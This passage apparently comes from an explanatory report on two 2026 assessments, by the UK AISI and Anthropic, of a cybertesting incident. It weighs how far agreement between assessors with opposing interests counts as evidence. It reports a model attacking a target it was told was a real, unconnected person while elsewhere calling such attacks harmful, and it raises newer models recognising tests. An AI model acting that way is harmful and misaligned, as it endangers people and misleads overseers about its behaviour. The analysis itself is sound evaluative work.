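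*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes replaying the scenario with changes. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

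Anthropic had built the model and would have gained from blaming the test. The institute had run the test that got out of control, so it would have gained from blaming the model. Anthropic's harsh description of its own product is therefore more convincing than the same words from a competitor. Because the two assessors had opposing interests, their agreement is also stronger evidence than agreement between two judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

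A second assessor doesn't resolve every doubt, however. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising a test. Having more assessors run the same replays wouldn't show which, because the models could recognise the test whoever ran it.
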